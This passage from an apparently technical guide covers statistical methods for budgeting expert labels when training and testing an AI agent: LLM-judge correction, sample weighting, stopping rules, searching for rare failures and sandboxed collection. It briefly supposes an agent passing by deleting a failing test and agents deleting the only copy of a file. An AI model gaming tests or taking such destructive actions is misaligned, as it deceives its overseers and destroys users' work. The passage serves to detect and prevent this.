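Using a language model as a judge can give a more precise estimate of the failure rate from the same number of expert verdicts. Suppose the judge reviews 1,000 more episodes from the final policy and labels 20% of them failures. In the 60 episodes that the expert also reviews, the judge labels 14 as failures and the expert labels 9. The judge therefore overstates the failure rate by 5/60, or 8.3 percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 11.7%. This method, called prediction-powered inference, remains valid when the judge is poor,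 but the confidence interval is then no narrower than one based on the expert's verdicts alone.

*Industrializing Prediction-Powered Inference* (Martinon, Merad and Raki, 2026) tested this method on 568 conversations with AI agents that experts had labelled safe or unsafe. The automated judge alone overestimated the share of unsafe conversations by 13 percentage points. Combining its labels with 100 expert labels gave confidence intervals as narrow as 143 to 157 expert labels would have given alone. At the same ratio, 60 expert labels would be equivalent to about 86 to 94, but the gain depends on how well the judge agrees with the expert.

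Martinon and colleagues recommend at least 50 expert labels in each group that needs its own correction. Sixty labels are therefore enough to estimate one overall failure rate, but not a separate rate for each kind of bug. When labels are scarcer, *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) suggests putting limits on the judge's possible error rates, which makes the estimate more precise but adds a small bias.

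The judge's errors depend on what the agent does, so the overseer has to measure them on the final policy. Ameur and colleagues cite an analysis in which three judges of web agents recognised 84–88% of successes in the shortest third of episodes but 18–48% in the longest third. In a partly simulated comparison of four agents, correcting a judge with error rates measured once left a bias of up to 24.5 points and never ranked all four agents correctly in 250 repetitions. Using human verdicts on a random sample of each agent's episodes kept the bias below 0.3 points.

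### How many demonstrations and rounds

After the test, 240 episodes remain for training. When Li and Zhang used between an eighth and a half of their budget for demonstrations, the share made little difference if demonstrations and other labels counted equally against the budget. A quarter, or 60 demonstrations, is a reasonable choice when the budget is measured in episodes. When it is measured in states, the theory favours labels on the learner's own states more strongly, and an eighth may be enough. Both shares are judgements, because the experiments used simulated robots.

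The remaining 180 episodes could be split into four rounds of 20, 40, 60 and 60. The first 20 should reveal a weak policy's most common mistakes, and later rounds may improve the policy much less, as happened with Boyalakuntla and colleagues' robot. The choice of four rounds is also a judgement, because many small rounds are better in theory but the expert must be available for each one.

### Whole episodes or a few steps from more of them

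If the expert charges for her time, the best number of labels per episode for estimating an average is

m = √((c/s) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

where c is the cost of starting on a new episode and s is the cost of each label. Medical researchers use the same formula to decide how many measurements to take from each patient. In *Employing multiple synchronous outcome samples per subject to improve study efficiency*, a patient costs 60 and a measurement 10. The formula suggests about four measurements each, at a total cost of 8,400. Three cost 8,640 and eight cost 9,660, so a small departure from the best number matters little.

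In the earlier reading-time example, the expert took 10 seconds to read a step and 30 to label one. If she must read all 40 steps before labelling any, c is 400 seconds, s is 30 seconds, and the best number of labels per episode is about seven. Including reading time, an episode takes 10 minutes if she labels seven steps and 27 minutes if she labels all 40.

For training, it makes sense to label somewhat more steps per episode than the formula gives, because extra labels from the same episode may help the learner more than they help estimate an average. Neighbouring steps can also show how to recover from a mistake, as Ye and colleagues' command-line experiment suggested.

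### Random or selected episodes

Labels on selected states overstate the agent's error rate. Suppose a gate flags 10% of states, and the agent is wrong in 30% of those and in 2% of the rest. Its true error rate is 4.8%, but labels from the flagged states alone would give an estimate of 30%. *Active Testing* (2021) points out that this bias does far more harm in testing than in training.

The overseer can correct the bias from uneven sampling if every state or episode had a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Suppose the agent runs 300 episodes, and 100 fail the test suite while 200 pass. The expert labels 40 of the failures and 20 of the passes, drawn at random from each group. She disagrees with 20% of the steps in the failures and 5% in the passes. The plain average over her 60 episodes is 15%.

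To correct the average, the overseer weights each episode by one divided by its chance of selection. Each labelled failure had a 40% chance and counts as 2.5 episodes, and each labelled pass had a 10% chance and counts as 10. The corrected rate is

(40 × 2.5 × 20% + 20 × 10 × 5%) / 300 = 10%

which is the true rate over all 300 episodes. The correction adds some variance of its own, as *On the reusability of samples in active learning* (2022) notes. Here, one unusual pass moves the estimate four times as much as one unusual failure. If the expert labelled only failures, no weighting could reveal an agent that passed by deleting the test for a broken feature.

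For the final test, a random sample is simpler and loses little. In simulations by Ameur and colleagues, choosing which episodes to check in the ideal way reduced the variance by only about 7% compared with checking at random. A practical version that learned how to choose from a first batch of labels gained almost nothing with 20,000 episodes. *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation* (2025) also found that sending a fixed share of cases, chosen at random, to a more accurate rater worked well in all its experiments.

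### Choosing a policy before the final test

Four rounds produce five policies, including the one cloned from demonstrations. Choosing the best by judging 60 episodes from each would use up the entire budget of 300.

Scoring the winning policy on the same episodes used to choose it makes it look better than it is. Suppose five policies each succeed 80% of the time, and the expert judges 60 separate episodes from each. The best of the five scores will average about 86% by luck alone. A policy that fails in 4.9% of episodes has a 5% chance of completing 60 without failure, but with five such policies, the chance that at least one does so is 23%.

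*Guarantees on Robot System Performance Using Stochastic Simulation Rollouts* (2023) proves that the upper limit on a chosen policy's failure rate is valid if the limits for all the candidates hold at once. With five candidates, this means allowing each limit a 1% chance of error instead of 5%. If the chosen policy has no failures in 60 test episodes, the limit on its failure rate is then 7.4% instead of 4.9%.

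It's better to choose the policy by its success on a separate set of tasks with automatic tests and show the expert only that policy. If she finds failures and the learner trains on them, the next policy needs new test tasks.

### When to stop

The disagreement rate estimated from the expert's labels is often too imprecise to show whether another round is worthwhile. With 20 random episodes and a disagreement rate near 10%, the standard error is about 3 points, so a fall from 10% to 7% could easily be chance. The overseer can instead run each new policy on 500 held-out tasks with automatic tests, which gives a pass rate with a standard error of at most 2.2 points.

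A single round may bring little improvement, so a workable rule is to stop if the automatic success rate has risen by less than 2 percentage points in total over the last two rounds. The 2-point threshold is a judgement. The unused episodes can go to the final test, where 120 episodes without failure would lower the upper limit on the failure rate from 4.9% to 2.5%.

During the final test, the overseer shouldn't keep checking an ordinary confidence interval and stop the test once the interval looks good. Ameur and colleagues simulated 200 tests, each checked after every episode up to 3,000. Ordinary 95% intervals contained the true rate at every check in only 53.5% of the tests, compared with 99.5% for a confidence sequence, a wider kind of interval designed for repeated checks. A confidence sequence requires that the agent stay the same and that tasks be drawn independently, so it can't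 combine evidence from different training rounds.

The simplest valid rule is to fix the number of test episodes in advance. If the agent must complete all 60 without failure, the test can end at the first failure, because the agent can no longer pass. Retraining the agent and testing it again gives it another chance to pass by luck, so an overseer who allows two attempts should require 74 failure-free episodes in each to keep the same 4.9% limit and 95% confidence overall.

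An evaluation that compares two policies can stop earlier. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) fixes the error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance, then decides after each pair of trials whether to continue. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) does the same with graded scores, such as the share of tests a repair passes.

### Rare severe failures

A small random sample will probably miss a severe failure that happens once in 1,000 episodes. Sixty episodes have a 6% chance of containing one, and even 300 have only a 26% chance. Kaur calculates that showing the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 trials without a failure.

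The limit is even weaker if the expert overlooks some failures. If she would notice only half of them and finds none in 60 episodes, the upper limit on the failure rate is 9.7% instead of 4.9%.

Deliberately looking for severe failures takes fewer labelled episodes than waiting for them to occur in ordinary ones. Suppose the agent has an opportunity to delete the only copy of a file in one episode in 50, and takes it 5% of the time, which makes one deletion in 1,000 episodes. If the overseer builds 60 episodes that all contain such an opportunity, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one deletion. If they see none, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the agent takes at most 4.9% of opportunities, which corresponds to about one deletion in 1,000 ordinary episodes. This estimate is reliable only if the overseer knows how often opportunities arise and can build realistic ones.

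Kaur recommends checking such a search on a model known to have the problem. If that model rarely deletes the file in the constructed episodes, a clean result for the new agent is only weak evidence that it lacks the problem. Kaur also counts a whole campaign as one trial when the tester uses each attempt to plan the next, because the attempts aren't independent.

Finding failures and measuring how common they are require different samples. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) ranks prompts that have shown no failure so far by how likely further runs are to reveal one. Failures found this way are useful for training, but their number doesn't estimate the overall failure rate.

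A program can often recognise a severe action, such as a deletion, in the record of an episode, so it can check every episode the agent runs without using the expert's time. If only a person can recognise the failure, the constructed episodes have to come from the 300 that the expert can label.

### Mistakes that must not happen during collection

Labels on finished episodes come too late to prevent harm in those episodes. Choosing which episodes to label increases the danger, because the agent has to run many more episodes than the expert labels. If the agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of taking a forbidden action in each episode, it has a 63% chance of taking one at least once in 1,000 episodes.

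For the bug-fixing agent, the overseer can reduce the danger in this order:

1. Run every episode on a copy of the project, without passwords or access to other systems.
2. Block forbidden actions with fixed rules. Record each attempt as a failure and have the expert label the state where it happened.
3. Require her approval before any action that might be irreversible and that the rules can't judge.

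Approvals take expert time that isn't included in the label count. If 2% of steps need approval, 1,000 episodes of 40 steps produce 800 requests. Where approval isn't practical and a mistake could cause serious harm, the learner shouldn't act at all during collection, so the overseer has to rely on demonstrations.

### An allocation when the expert reads every episode in full

In this case, the budget is 300 episodes and the expert labels every step of each training episode.

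| Use | Episodes | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 60 | A quarter of the training episodes, to avoid wasting labels on a very weak first policy | Judgement, guided by experiments on simulated robots |
| Round 1 | 20, all random | Enough to reveal common mistakes and give a first estimate of ρ | Judgement |
| Round 2 | 40: 20 failures and 20 passes | Some failures to learn from, and some passes to find mistakes that the tests miss | Judgement |
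| Round 3 | 60: 40 failures and 20 passes | More failures, because they should now be rarer and more varied | Judgement |
| Round 4 | 60: 40 failures and 20 passes | The same as round 3, unless the stopping rule ends training first | Judgement |
| Final test | 60, all random | No failures would limit the failure rate to 4.9% | The limit is a calculation, and accepting it is a judgement |

From round 2, the overseer draws episodes at random from the failures and from the passes, and records each group's size so that weighting can correct the error rate. If a round has too few failures, passes can fill the remaining places.

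If the expert takes 20 seconds to perform a step, a demonstration takes 13 minutes, a fully labelled episode 27 minutes, and a test verdict about 7 minutes. The whole plan takes 100 hours, including 80 hours for the 180 labelled episodes. Those episodes provide 7,200 labels, which are about as informative as 820 independent labels for estimating an average.

An overseer who can accept a failure rate of up to 9.5% could use only 30 episodes for testing and add the other 30 to training. If the main concern is a severe failure that only a person can recognise, round 4 would be better used for 60 constructed episodes.

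### An allocation when the expert can label single steps

Now suppose the expert can label several steps after reading one two-minute summary of the episode so far. The expert could then label steps from many more than 300 episodes in the same 100 hours.

| Use | Hours | What the expert does | Reason | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 6.7 | Performs 30 tasks | An eighth of 240, since the theory is now more favourable to labels | Judgement |
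| Twelve rounds | 84 | Labels 8 steps in each of 840 episodes | One seven-hour day per round, with retraining overnight | Judgement |
| Check of the summaries | 2.6 | Labels 40 steps again after reading everything before them | Shows how often a summary leads to a different label | Judgement |
| Final test | 6.7 | Reads 60 random episodes in full | No failures would limit the failure rate to 4.9% | The limit is a calculation, and accepting it is a judgement |

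The number of labels per episode is a compromise. If a summary takes as long as four labels and ρ is 0.2, the formula gives four labels per episode. The next table shows what 84 hours would allow.

| Labels per episode | Episodes | Labels | Independent labels they are worth for an average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,016 | 2,016 | 2,016 |
| 4 | 1,260 | 5,040 | 3,150 |
| 8 | 840 | 6,720 | 2,800 |
| 40 | 229 | 9,160 | 1,041 |

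The allocation with eight labels per episode is worth 11% less than the one with four for estimating an average, but it gives the learner 33% more labels. Its 6,720 labels are nearly as many as in the first allocation and come from almost five times as many episodes.

To choose the eight steps, the overseer divides each episode into ten blocks of four steps. The expert labels one block drawn at random and the block with the highest gate score among the other nine. The random blocks give an unbiased estimate of the error rate without weighting, with a standard error of about 2 percentage points per round if the rate is near 10%. Neighbouring steps may be more alike than a ρ of 0.2 implies, which would make the estimate less precise.

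The summaries are the weak point of this arrangement, so the overseer should do the 40-step check during the first round, before most of the hours are used. If more than four of the 40 labels change after a full reading, returning to the first allocation would be safer. This cutoff is a judgement call, and some labels may change only because the expert isn't perfectly consistent.
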